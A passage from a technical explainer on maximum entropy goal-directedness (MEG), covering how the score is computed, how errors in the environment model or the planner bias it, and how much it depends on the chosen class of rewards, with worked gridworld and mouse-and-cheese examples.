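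MacDermott and colleagues describe the limiting policy as choosing uniformly among the best or worst actions, which is correct for a single decision but can be wrong for several. At the junction, the most random policy that avoids G turns left two times out of three, because two of the three runs that miss G start with a left turn. If the policy chose uniformly there, the agent that always turns left would score 0 for avoiding G instead of 0.29.

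### Searching for the reward as well

For unknown-reward MEG, the algorithm adjusts both β and the reward's parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Each round runs one planning pass, then takes a gradient ascent step in β and θ.

When each parameter in θ is the reward for reaching one state, its slope depends on how often the observed policy visits that state minus how often the soft-optimal policy does. For example, the junction agent always turns left and then acts at random, so it always visits H and never visits G. Suppose the only adjustable parameters are the rewards for H and G, both starting at 0, with β fixed at 1. The first soft-optimal policy is then uniform, and it visits H half the time and G a quarter of the time. With a step size of 1, the reward for H rises to 0.5 and the reward for G falls to −0.25. This step raises the score from 0 to 0.26, and later steps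 raise it toward 0.69.

The published pseudocode for this algorithm has two small errors. Line 8 sets θ to β plus the step instead of θ plus the step. Followed literally, this line would, in every round, discard the reward learned so far and set each parameter to a value close to β.

The other slip is in the slope for θ, which lacks a factor of β. The identity contains β times the reward, so the correct slope is

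β (E_π[∇R] − E_soft[∇R])

where ∇R is the change in total reward per unit change in each parameter, and the second average is over runs of the soft-optimal policy. Omitting a positive β only changes the size of the step. If β is negative, however, the printed formula moves θ in the direction that lowers the score. Gleave and Toyer's version correctly has no such factor, because they fix β at 1.

Fixing β at 1 also makes sense for MEG when the reward class contains every multiple of each of its rewards, including negative ones, because scaling a reward has the same effect as scaling β. The open-source library imitation, whose algorithm MacDermott and colleagues adapted for their experiments, has no separate β.

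### Neural-network rewards

If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and β is fixed at 1, the argument from straight lines still applies. Each policy's expected reward plus entropy is now a plane over the weights, and the soft value is the height of the highest plane at each point, so the score has no false peaks.

The argument fails for a neural network, because its output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Suppose the reward for cheese is max(0, θ), the output of a common type of artificial neuron, and the reward for no cheese is 0. If θ starts at −1, both rewards are 0 and the forecast is uniform. A small change in θ doesn't affect the forecast, so the slope is zero and the search stops with a score of 0. For the 80% mouse, the highest possible score is 0.19, at θ = 1.39. With larger networks, the score can have many such plateaus, as well as peaks of different heights.

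The search therefore gives a lower bound on unknown-reward MEG. If planning is exact, every score the search finds is attained by some reward in the class, so the maximum over the class is at least that high and may be much higher.

For an optimal policy in a gridworld, MacDermott and colleagues report a score of 37.8 for the environment's own reward but an average of only 34.3 for the best reward their network found. The true maximum should be at least 37.8, because the environment's reward depends only on the state and a network with 256 hidden units should be able to represent it on such a small grid. The search may have stopped at a poor local maximum, or it may have stopped too early, since the best β for an optimal policy is infinite. MacDermott and colleagues averaged several runs from different random starting points. Each run gives a lower bound, so the highest score would have been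 a better estimate than the average.

Wider networks should make the problem less severe. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* that, for networks with one hidden layer, the departure from concavity shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of hidden units. Going from 256 units to 25,600 would cut their bound by a factor of ten. But the number of steps in their guarantee is inversely proportional to the eighth power of the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the steps by 256. The result is encouraging as theory but is of little use for judging whether a particular search has finished.

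On a small grid, giving each cell its own reward value avoids the difficulty. The reward is then linear in its parameters and can represent any reward that depends only on the cell. A reward that is linear in a state's observed features can be much more restrictive. In a tutorial for the imitation library, a linear reward model could not reproduce an optimal policy's visits in a gridworld, even when trained on the exact visit frequencies.

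### Counting the operations

With S states and A actions, the table of dynamics has S × A × S entries, one probability for each state, action and next state. Each time step of the soft recursion uses every entry once, so a planning pass over T steps takes about T × S² × A multiplications. The code in imitation does this calculation directly, then runs a second pass forwards in time to calculate how often the soft-optimal policy visits each state. The search uses those frequencies to compute the average reward. The forward pass takes as much computation as the planning pass.

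The count below is for a grid of 40 cells with 4 actions and runs of 50 steps. By default, the library updates the reward at most 1,000 times, and it stops sooner if the predicted and observed visits agree to within 0.001 for every state. The ten restarts are assumed for illustration.

| Part of the search | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| One time step (40 × 4 × 40) | 6,400 |
| One planning pass | 320,000 |
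| Planning and forward passes | 640,000 |
| 1,000 updates | 640 million |
| Ten restarts | 6.4 billion |

A laptop can manage this easily, and MacDermott and colleagues did run their experiments on one.

If each action can lead to at most two cells, skipping the zeros in the table cuts a planning pass from 320,000 multiplications to 16,000. Doubling the grid's length and width quadruples the number of cells, so a pass that doesn't skip the zeros needs 16 times as many multiplications.

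When a task has no fixed end, one usually discounts later rewards and repeats the recursion until the values settle. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, it takes 459 sweeps to guarantee that the error has shrunk a hundredfold, and this number replaces T in the count. Economists have had a similar problem since at least 1987, when John Rust introduced a "nested fixed-point" method for inferring people's preferences from their choices. His method also solves a planning problem for each set of preferences it considers.

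### When nobody can list the states

The calculation is infeasible when the state is an image. Even an 8 by 8 pixel black-and-white image has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. With four actions, a single time step of the full recursion would take about 10³⁹ multiplications. A computer doing 10¹⁸ multiplications per second would need more than 40 trillion years for that step. A 64 by 64 pixel image has about 10¹²³³ possible values.

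Text also has too many states. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. When an action only adds a token to the text, each action has one outcome, so skipping zeros removes one of the two factors of S, but the remaining factor is still far too large.

Most of these images and texts would never occur, so a practical method must generalise from the ones that do. The usual approach is to train a neural network to estimate soft values from sampled runs. The computation required then depends on the amount of training, not on the number of possible states, but each candidate reward now requires solving a separate reinforcement learning problem. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of updates needed to solve each problem typically grows as the inverse square of the permitted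 error, so halving the error takes four times as many updates.

To avoid solving for the policy from scratch after every reward change, Zhang and colleagues change the reward slightly, improve the existing policy a little, and repeat. In their experiments with simulated robots, they ran ten episodes between reward changes and started each round with the networks from the previous one. This saves computation, but the policy is never quite soft-optimal for the current reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that alternate between opposing reward and policy updates often train unstably.

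Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the alternation. They first fit a model of the observed policy, then work backwards to the soft values and the reward. On maze and robotics tasks, this was two to three times faster than the fastest competing methods in most settings. But the derivation assumes that the observed policy is soft-optimal for some reward, while MEG is meant to measure how nearly that is true for rewards in a chosen class. The method would need substantial changes before it could be used to compute MEG.

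Other measures avoid the loop. Xu and Rivera's classifier relies on planning done in advance, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines agents' internals without assuming a particular form of reward.

### Errors in opposite directions

Approximation can introduce errors in both halves of the search, and these errors can push the score in opposite directions. Trying too few rewards can make the score too low, because the search may miss the best one.

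Imperfect planning can make it too high. By the log-probability identity, the score for a given β is

β × (observed average reward) − V_1 + T ln n

This shortcut is useful in a large environment because it needs only the average reward and one soft value, V_1, but it gives too high a score if the planner misses the best policy. V_1 is the highest sum that any policy attains, so an observer who uses a worse policy's sum underestimates V_1, which the formula subtracts. Zhang and colleagues express the same fact by writing the log-likelihood of the observed behaviour as a minimum over policies.

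For the 72% agent at β = 2.043, the true soft value is 2.37 and the score is 0.49. Suppose the planner has made no progress and still has the uniform policy, whose sum is 1.90. The formula then gives 0.96, almost twice the correct score. The uniform policy also reaches G 25% of the time whatever β is, so the slope is always 0.47. The score therefore rises without limit as β increases, and the search finds no peak. At β = 10 the score is 4.7, although the maximum possible at the junction is 1.39. A score above T ln n always indicates an error, but most planning errors are too small to produce one.

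With both kinds of error present, the sign of the total is unknown. Consider again the agent that always turns left and then acts at random, whose unknown-reward MEG is 0.69 when the class contains a reward at G and a reward at H. Suppose the search tries only the reward at G. The best β is minus infinity, and the score depends on which way of avoiding G the planner finds:

| Policy found by the planner | Estimated soft value | Score from the identity |
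|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of each run that avoids G (correct) | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Always left, then random | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always left, then always the same action | 0 | 1.39 |

In the middle row, the two errors cancel exactly, and the observer gets the right score from the wrong reward and a bad plan.

Even the direction of the planning error is certain only when the estimated soft value belongs to an actual policy. A neural network's estimate may be higher than any policy could attain. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but the network's estimate of each is wrong by +1 or −1 at random. The true soft value is 0.69, but the estimated soft values average 0.91, because ln Σ exp gives more weight to overestimates. This error would make the score too low. Kang proves that the ln Σ exp step never enlarges the biggest error in its inputs, but errors from different time steps can add up. An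 error of up to 0.1 nats at each of 50 steps could change the score by as much as 5 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues' pseudocode computes its final answer by averaging the log-probabilities that the forecast gives to the observed actions, instead of using the shortcut. If the forecast is badly planned, this result can also be too high or too low. The uniform policy would give the 72% agent a score of 0. A flawed planner that happened to reproduce the agent's own habits would give it more than 0.49, because the forecast would include regularities that the reward doesn't explain.

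They say the algorithm gives an "approximate lower bound" when the observer estimates soft values and expected rewards by sampling or similar methods. Such a bound can be higher than the true score. A useful check is to continue planning with the reward and β fixed. If the score from the identity keeps falling, the planner had not finished, and the earlier score was too high.

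## Why is a model of the environment needed, and what if it is wrong?

An observer who watches an agent for long enough can learn everything about what it does and still be unable to compute its MEG. The log-probability identity shows what is missing. For a given reward and a given β, the score is

β × (the agent's average reward) − V_1 + T ln n

The observer can estimate the first term by averaging the total reward of the recorded runs. The last term requires only the number of decisions and the number of actions. But the soft value V_1 is a maximum over all policies, so it depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

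Take the junction agent that always goes right and then up. Every run in its record is the same: from A to B to G, with a reward of 1. Three other runs are possible, and the record contains none of them. In the maze as described so far, none of the three reaches G. Suppose, though, that some of them lead to G through hidden passages:

| Other runs that reach G | Soft value V_1 at β = 1 | MEG for the reward at G |
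|---|---|---|
| None | 1.744 | 1.386 |
| One | 2.006 | 0.693 |
| Two | 2.214 | 0.288 |
| All three | 2.386 | 0 |

The record is identical in all four cases, but the scores range from the maximum to zero. More runs wouldn't help, because each would produce the same record. This is why MacDermott and colleagues say MEG can't be computed from observational data alone.

The problem is worst for the most competent agents. An observer sees only a single path from an agent that never makes a mistake, but can learn the layout of the whole maze from the record of an agent that acts at random, because that agent eventually tries everything.

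### Running the environment without describing it

MacDermott and colleagues require only "black-box access" to the environment, meaning that the observer can run any policy in it and measure the variables that the candidate rewards depend on. The observer doesn't need a written table of transition probabilities. At the junction, four trial runs would show which row of the table is correct. If outcomes are random, the observer has to repeat the trials. For example, 100 attempts at the risky shortcut would estimate its 50% chance of success with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

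Running policies also keeps an observer from being misled by hidden common causes. A hospital's records might show that patients on a stronger drug die more often, because doctors give it to the sickest patients. An observer who built a model from those records without knowing how sick each patient was would conclude that the drug kills. Assigning the drug at random would prevent this mistake.

This kind of access is easy to get for a video game, which one can restart as often as one likes, but it may be impossible where trial and error is unsafe. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, give clinical decisions and autonomous driving as examples. In such cases, the observer must plan with an estimated model, which may be wrong.

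### The junction with left and right swapped

Suppose the observer's model of the junction is correct except that it swaps where "left" and "right" lead from A. In the model, going right leads to the dead end H. In the real maze, the agent still goes right and then up, which takes it to G.

With the reward at G, the forecast now expects a competent agent to go left at A. These are the results for different values of β, with the score averaged over the agent's real actions:

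| β | Forecast for "right" at A | Forecast for "up" at B | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.549 | 0.423 | 0.634 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.731 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.881 | −0.388 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.993 | −2.947 |

Raising β improves the forecast at B but makes it worse at A. The best compromise is β = ln √3, or 0.549, which gives a score of 0.069, close to that of an aimless agent. With the correct model, the same agent would score 1.386, the maximum, because it pursues G perfectly.

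The usual search would not find the 0.069, because the agent's observed average reward is 1 and the soft-optimal policy in the model earns less than that at every finite β. The search therefore keeps raising β, and the score falls without limit. MEG can't be negative, so a negative result is a sign that the model or the planning is wrong.

An observer who ran the agent in a faulty simulator, instead of watching it in the real maze, would get a third answer. There, the agent goes right, lands in H and never reaches G, so it would score 0.29 for *avoiding* G.

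This error is easy to catch if the record includes states, because the record then shows the agent going right and arriving at B. Errors about actions the agent never takes are harder to catch, because nothing in the record contradicts them.

### A false goal that fits perfectly

Now suppose the observer can consider any reward over states. A reward of 2 at H and 1 at G predicts the agent's actions almost perfectly in the swapped model, because "right" appears to lead to the larger reward and "up" is still the better choice at B. At β = 5 the score is 1.376, and it approaches 1.386 as β grows. The agent never visits H, but the observer would conclude that it is strongly goal-directed and wants most to be at H.

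A reward that predicts the agent's actions perfectly also predicts which states it visits if the dynamics are correct, but with the wrong dynamics a reward can predict one correctly and not the other. In the swapped model, a competent agent rewarded only at G goes through B to G, as in the record, but it turns left to get there, so this reward predicts the right visits and the wrong first action. The reward that favours H predicts both actions correctly, but it also predicts that the agent will spend its time at H. Comparing predicted visits with recorded ones would therefore show that the goal is false, even though the score looks excellent.

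The choice of reward can't compensate for some errors in the model. If the model has both exits from A leading to B, no reward over states can favor one exit over the other. The agent's score then can't exceed 0.693, all of it from the choice at B.

Other errors in the model don't affect the score. Suppose the observer of the 80% mouse wrongly believes that the floor is slippery, so that one step in ten goes the wrong way. Each step then has a weaker effect on the reward in the model, but the β found by the search rises from 0.69 to 0.87 to compensate, so the forecast is still 0.8 and the score is still 0.19.

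A wrong model can also raise the score for a fixed reward. If every run through the maze leads to G, the agent's true score is 0. An observer who doesn't know about the hidden passages would calculate 1.386 from the same record.

### The missing term in the identity

When the observer plans with the wrong dynamics, the log-probability identity needs a correction, which Zeng and colleagues derived. In the notation used here, the average log-probability of the agent's actions is

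β × (average reward) − V_1 + Σ_t E[ V_{t+1}(next state in the model) − V_{t+1}(real next state) ]

All the soft values come from the observer's model. At the swapped junction with β = 0.549, the first two parts give 0.549 − 1.554 = −1.005. The model predicts that the first step leads to H, where the soft value is 0.693, but the agent arrives at B, where it is 1.005. The correction is 0.693 − 1.005 = −0.312, which brings the total to −1.317. Adding 2 ln 2 gives the score of 0.069.

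Zeng and colleagues also proved that the correction is small if the model is accurate, on average, for the states the agent visits and the actions it takes there. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a similar result: the correction shrinks with the square root of the model's error along the agent's path. Both results seem to suggest that the observer needs to know only the part of the environment the agent uses.

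That would be a mistake for a score. Suppose the observer's model has no hidden passages. The model is exactly right about everything the always-right-then-up agent does, so the correction is zero. The observer calculates a score of 1.386 whichever of the four values in the first table is the true one. The error is in V_1, which the observer also calculates from the model. The theorems show that two ways of scoring a forecast nearly agree when both use the same estimated model. They don't compare that forecast with the one that the true dynamics would give.

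### What happens to a learner with the wrong dynamics

Most theory about wrong dynamics in IRL concerns learning a skill. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that knows how often an expert visits each state but has to act in an environment with different dynamics. The learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL to find a policy that visits each state as often as the expert does.

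Their simplest example has two actions. In the learner's environment, the first always leads to a good state and the second always leads to a bad one. In the expert's environment, the first action instead leads to the bad state with probability ε. The expert always chooses the first action, so it ends up in the bad state a fraction ε of the time. The learner mistakes these accidental visits for a preference and reproduces them by choosing the second action with probability ε.

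To state the general result, Viano and colleagues measure the distance d between two dynamics. For each state and action, they add up the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities, and d is the largest of these sums. In the example, d = 2ε. They then compare the learner with one whose expert had the same dynamics as its own, and prove that the difference in total reward is at most

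γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest absolute reward. This bound grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose the two models disagree about where 1% of the probability goes, so d = 0.02, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8 out of a possible 20. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 out of a possible 200, so it guarantees almost nothing.

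Viano and colleagues call the bound tight. In their example, the loss is γd/(1 − γ). Both the loss and the bound are proportional to d, but the bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

They also propose to remedy this by training the learner against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. In gridworld experiments, this did better than the standard method when the expert's environment was much noisier than expected, and sometimes slightly worse when it was not. Using this method to compute MEG would be odd, because the forecast would describe an agent that expects an opponent to interfere with its actions.

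The bound on the learner's reward doesn't carry over to a goal-directedness score, because MEG depends on predicting actions, and a learner can earn nearly as much as the expert while choosing quite different ones. A lemma in the same paper is more relevant because it limits how far apart the soft-optimal policies for the *same* reward can be under two dynamics, so it applies directly to the forecasts. But the limit is weak. With two actions, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, it gives no information once the models disagree about more than a third of a percent of the probability. It also applies to differences in probability, not in log-probability. Lowering a forecast from 0.01 to 0.001 is a small change in probability, but it reduces the log-probability by 2.3 nats each time the agent takes that action.

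### Small errors and large jumps

The lemma assumes a fixed β, but MEG searches over all values of β, so a small error in the model can make the score much too high. Suppose each exit from the middle of the corridor leads to the cheese with probability exactly 0.5, and a toy always rolls left. Its true score for cheese is 0. Now suppose the observer's model gives the left exit a probability of 0.501 and the right exit 0.5. Left is then slightly better, and a large enough β turns that small advantage into a confident prediction. With rewards of +1 and −1, a β of about 2,300 predicts "left" with 99% probability. As β grows further, the score approaches its maximum of 0.69.

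The same thing would happen with 0.5000001. MEG does not depend on the scale of the reward, so a difference in reward counts however small it is. An observer can guard against this by looking at the best β as well as the score, or by changing the model slightly and recalculating the score.

In any given environment, a small enough error in the model can raise the score a lot but lower it only a little. For any finite β, the forecast changes smoothly with the dynamics, so the β that was best under the true dynamics gives nearly the same score under a model close enough to the true one. Searching over β can only improve on that score.

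### What happens to the inferred reward

The strongest negative results are about the reward that IRL infers. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an IRL algorithm with the wrong dynamics can't be guaranteed to find a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, under any of the standard models of behaviour, including maximum causal entropy. They presumed that nearly correct dynamics would lead to a nearly correct reward, but left the question open.

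*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the assumed dynamics are wrong, however slightly, an algorithm can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward it infers and the true one.

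The proof relies on rewards that cancel out in the observer's model. Suppose that, in this model, an action leads to either of two squares with equal probability. Rewards of +50 and −50 on the two squares average to 0, so they have no effect on the forecast. If the real probabilities are 51% for the +50 square and 49% for the other, the action's expected reward is 1. A smaller error requires larger rewards for the same effect, but the theorem places no limit on their size.

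Skalse and Abate give a more natural example on a grid. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives +1 for each of these three moves. Another gives −1 for going straight right and +2 for each diagonal. On the slippery floor, both average +1. On a dry floor, where the diagonals never happen, the first reward favours going right and the second opposes it. (The numbers here are one way of filling in their example.)

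Small errors in the discount factor matter just as much. A reward function can give the agent a positive reward now and a negative one later that cancel exactly at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.91. By contrast, Skalse and Abate note that a wrong value for the weight on entropy, which corresponds to 1/β, does not affect the inferred ranking of policies.

These are worst-case results. Their later monograph, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of human behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward. Restricting the reward class can also help by excluding the pairs of rewards that cause the problem. But allowing only rewards that depend on states isn't always enough, since the +50 and −50 above are rewards for states.

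A wrong model of the environment mainly affects which goal MEG identifies, because rewards that predict the same behavior get the same score. But even a slightly wrong model can easily mislead someone who wants to know *what* a system is pursuing, as well as how strongly.

### Two agents that differ in one state

Even with a perfect model of the environment's dynamics, MEG depends on where the agent spends its time. Suppose a building has two doors. The first leads to a maze with ten successive choices between two actions, where only one sequence of choices reaches a prize. The second leads to a room with ten similar choices, where no sequence reaches a prize. Two agents have the same policy once they are through a door. Both would always make the right choice in the maze and act at random in the other room. They differ only in that one always takes the first door and the other always takes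 the second.

When the reward is for reaching the prize, the first agent scores 11 ln 2 = 7.62, the maximum. The second agent never reaches the prize, but neither do 2,047 of the 2,048 possible runs, so it scores only 0.0005 for avoiding the prize. Adding more choices to the maze would widen the gap without limit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores in this way.

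If someone placed the second agent inside the maze, it would solve the maze at once and score 6.93 for its ten choices. The agent already had this skill, but MEG gives no weight to states that the agent doesn't reach. A low score in one setting is therefore weak evidence about what the same system would do in another.

### Changing the world and watching the agent

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour in a particular setting. Kenton and colleagues, including MacDermott and Everitt, take this approach. They judge whether a system is an agent by whether it would adapt to the intervention. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

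The main example is a mouse that can't see the cheese but knows there is a 90% chance it is on the right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the mouse's steps take it the wrong way. Stepping right gets the cheese 70% of the time and stepping left 30%, so the mouse always steps right. A clockwork toy that always rolls right behaves the same way and gets the same MEG, 0.69.

Now an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time. Once the mouse learns this, it steps left, while the toy still rolls right. The experimenter could instead leave the cheese where it was and make the ice so slippery that three quarters of all steps go the wrong way. The mouse would again switch to stepping left, because that would be the best way to end up on the right.

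To tell the toy from the mouse, the observer has to pool the situations before and after the change and use one β for both. Computing MEG separately for each would not reveal the difference, because the toy misses the cheese as often as possible after the change, and the unsigned measure gives reliable failure the same 0.69 as reliable success. Over the two situations together, the toy gets the cheese half the time, no more often than by chance, so its score falls to 0, while the mouse's stays at 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention running MEG on such altered environments as a possible extension for future work.

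The two approaches also differ in what they test. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a lasting change, which the system can learn about, from a one-off change after learning has finished. A thermostat does not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. In the same way, they count the training of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces, whereas MEG can give that policy a high score.

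MacDermott and colleagues object that the test depends on an arbitrary choice of which variables to label "mechanisms", such as the rule for where the cheese goes, and which to treat as ordinary facts, such as where it is today. They show that the algorithm finds an agent in one description of the mouse but not in another, although both descriptions are essentially the same causal model and have the same MEG.

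Interventions require more access than MEG does. To test adaptation, the observer must alter the agent's environment and put the agent back in it, whereas computing MEG only requires running other policies in the existing environment, without disturbing the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that experiments of this kind can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The result requires, among other conditions, that the agent see the whole state, act optimally and generalise perfectly to every new environment, which is unlikely for agents built on language models. If the cheese is moved and the mouse still steps to the right, the mouse may never have been pursuing the cheese, or it may not have noticed the change.

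## How much does the score depend on the class of rewards?

An observer with a perfect model of the environment still has to choose which rewards to try. That choice alone can change the score for the same behaviour from zero to its maximum.

### A reward that fits anything

Take any policy π that gives every action some probability. Let the reward for each action be the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it:

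r(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

In the soft value recursion with β = 1, Q at the last decision is ln π(a | s), so the soft value is ln Σ π(a | s) = ln 1 = 0 in every state. One step earlier, every possible next state is worth 0, so Q is again ln π(a | s) and the soft value is again 0. The same is true at every earlier step. The soft-optimal policy, exp(Q − V), is therefore π itself. This works for any dynamics because the transition probabilities only multiply zeros.

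No forecast can beat the true policy, so if the reward class contains this reward, the score is

T ln n − (causal entropy of π)

This measures only how predictable the agent's actions are. The two junction agents from earlier both reach G 72% of the time and score 0.49 for a reward at G. The one that always goes right and then goes up with probability 0.72 now scores 0.79. The one that goes right with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.8 scores 0.54, if it acts at random in the dead end. If a policy never takes some action, matching it exactly would require a reward of ln 0, or minus infinity, for that action, but a large enough negative reward comes as close as one likes. Every deterministic policy therefore gets the maximum score, as MacDermott and colleagues point out.

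The observer also no longer needs a model of the environment. The formula uses only how often the agent takes each action in each state, which a long enough record shows. This is possible only because the score no longer depends on what the actions cause. The agent that always goes right and then up scores 1.386 whether or not the hidden passages lead to G. With a reward at G, the same agent's score ranged from 1.386 to 0.

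Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that makes a given policy soft-optimal. With β = 1 and a discount factor γ, these are the rewards

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state, and turns out to be the soft value. A reward over S states and A actions has SA numbers. A policy fixes only S(A − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the S values of v account for the rest. Setting v to zero removes the dynamics from the formula. The resulting reward describes an agent with no interest in where its actions lead, and such an agent would go on doing the same thing after any change to the world.

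Watching the agent under two different dynamics makes a perfect fit harder. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, at most one reward, up to an added constant, is consistent with both policies. But the clockwork toy still passes this test, because a reward for rolling left predicts it perfectly in both environments.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) reach a similar conclusion by letting the observer choose the environment as well as the goal. They prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only optimal policy for some combination of environment and goal. They doubt that asking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for something can separate agents from non-agents.

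### Why rewards over states can fail to fit

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial fit by leaving the agent's actions out of the reward. To see how much this excludes, consider a discounted problem with no fixed end, and let the reward r(s) depend only on the current state. With β absorbed into the reward, the soft value satisfies

V(s) = r(s) + ln Σ_a exp(γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′))

All the actions available in a state earn the same immediate reward, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

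ln [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] V(s′)

The S soft values therefore determine the whole policy. Adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the policy, because the action probabilities in each state must still add up to 1. That leaves at most S − 1 free numbers, while a policy has S(A − 1). On a grid with 40 cells and 4 actions, the soft-optimal policies for state rewards form a family of at most 39 dimensions in a space of 120. Cao and colleagues express the same fact as a system of equations for V that usually has no solution. The family is even smaller when different actions have the same effects, and it contains only the uniform policy if all the actions in each state lead to the same place.

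The smallest example has two states and two actions. A fox lives in a narrow cage, and at each step it chooses to be at the left end or the right end next. From either end, the log-odds of choosing right are γ(V_right − V_left). So a reward over positions always predicts the same probability of choosing right, wherever the fox is now. These are the scores per step for three foxes that start at either end with equal probability:

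| Habit | Best reward over positions | Best reward over positions and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the left end | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Paces from end to end | 0 | 0.69 |
| Stays wherever it starts | 0 | 0.69 |

The fox paces in a perfectly regular pattern, but a reward that depends only on where the fox is can't explain why it keeps leaving each place, so its score is low. A low score seems right if pacing is a nervous habit, but wrong if the fox is pacing for exercise.

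### When states give the actions away

Leaving actions out of the reward helps only if the states don't reveal which actions the agent took. Suppose every action leads to a state that the agent can reach in no other way. The observer can then assign the reward ln π(a | s) to the resulting state, which gives the same trivial fit with a reward that depends only on states.

If a language model's state is the text so far and each action adds a token, the state lists all of the model's past actions. A sufficiently flexible reward over texts can therefore explain any way of writing. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output would not be very insightful. An observer would learn more from rewards over something the text affects, such as whether a program the model writes passes its tests. Using the test results requires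 running that program and also the programs the model could have written instead.

Rewards over whole histories have the same problem. A reward of 1 for the exact sequence left, right, left, right, and 0 for every other sequence, predicts the pacing fox perfectly. Xu and Rivera note that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to histories. MacDermott and colleagues' general definition lets the observer pick any set of target variables and consider every reward over their joint values. If the observer picked the state at every step, these would include the reward for the fox's exact sequence. Their experiments avoid this by using a reward that depends on one state at a time.

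### Coarse outcomes and missing ones

Even when outcomes don't reveal the actions, the observer must decide how finely to describe the outcomes. Suppose a mouse chooses among four doors. One leads to cheddar, one to brie, and two to empty rooms. The mouse always takes the cheddar door.

If the observer records only whether the mouse gets cheese, the most random policy that always succeeds chooses evenly between the two cheese doors, so the score is ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. If the observer records which cheese the mouse gets, a reward for cheddar predicts the door exactly, and the score is ln 4 = 1.39. A mouse that picks between the cheese doors at random scores 0.69 either way, because the extra detail doesn't help predict its choice.

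The score also depends on how the actions are described. If the observer records only whether the mouse chose a cheese door or an empty one, there are two actions instead of four, and no mouse can score more than 0.69.

With two possible outcomes, the unknown-reward search needs only one calculation. Every reward favours the first outcome, favours the second or is indifferent, and the unsigned measure gives the same score for a reward and its opposite. With three outcomes, there is a continuum of rewards to search, because the middle outcome can be worth anything between the best and the worst.

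The observer may also leave out the outcome that the agent cares about. If the mouse is thirsty and always takes a door that leads to water, a record of whether it got cheese may provide no evidence that it has a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that an agent may have goals even when those variables provide no evidence of them.

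The instruction is especially easy to leave out of the target variables when a system follows instructions. Suppose a robot goes left or right as its owner tells it to, and the owner asks for each equally often. If the reward can depend only on the robot's final position, the score is 0, because the robot ends up on each side half the time. The score rises to 0.69 if the reward can also depend on the instruction. MacDermott and colleagues note that the target variables must include the instruction for such an agent, even though the agent can't influence it.

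### Means that look like ends

People who worry about an agent's long-term plans might fear that they have to include outcomes in the distant future. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this less pressing. Let D be the agent's decisions, T some later target variables, and M a set of intermediate variables. Suppose that M *screens off* T from D. In other words, once we know M, the decisions carry no further information about T, either as causes of it or through a common cause. Then

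MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_M(D)

where each side is the maximum over all rewards on the variables in the subscript. The agent looks at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variables as towards the target.

The proof turns any reward on the target into a reward on the intermediates. Give each value m of the intermediates the average reward that follows from it:

R_M(m) = Σ_t P(t | m) R_T(t)

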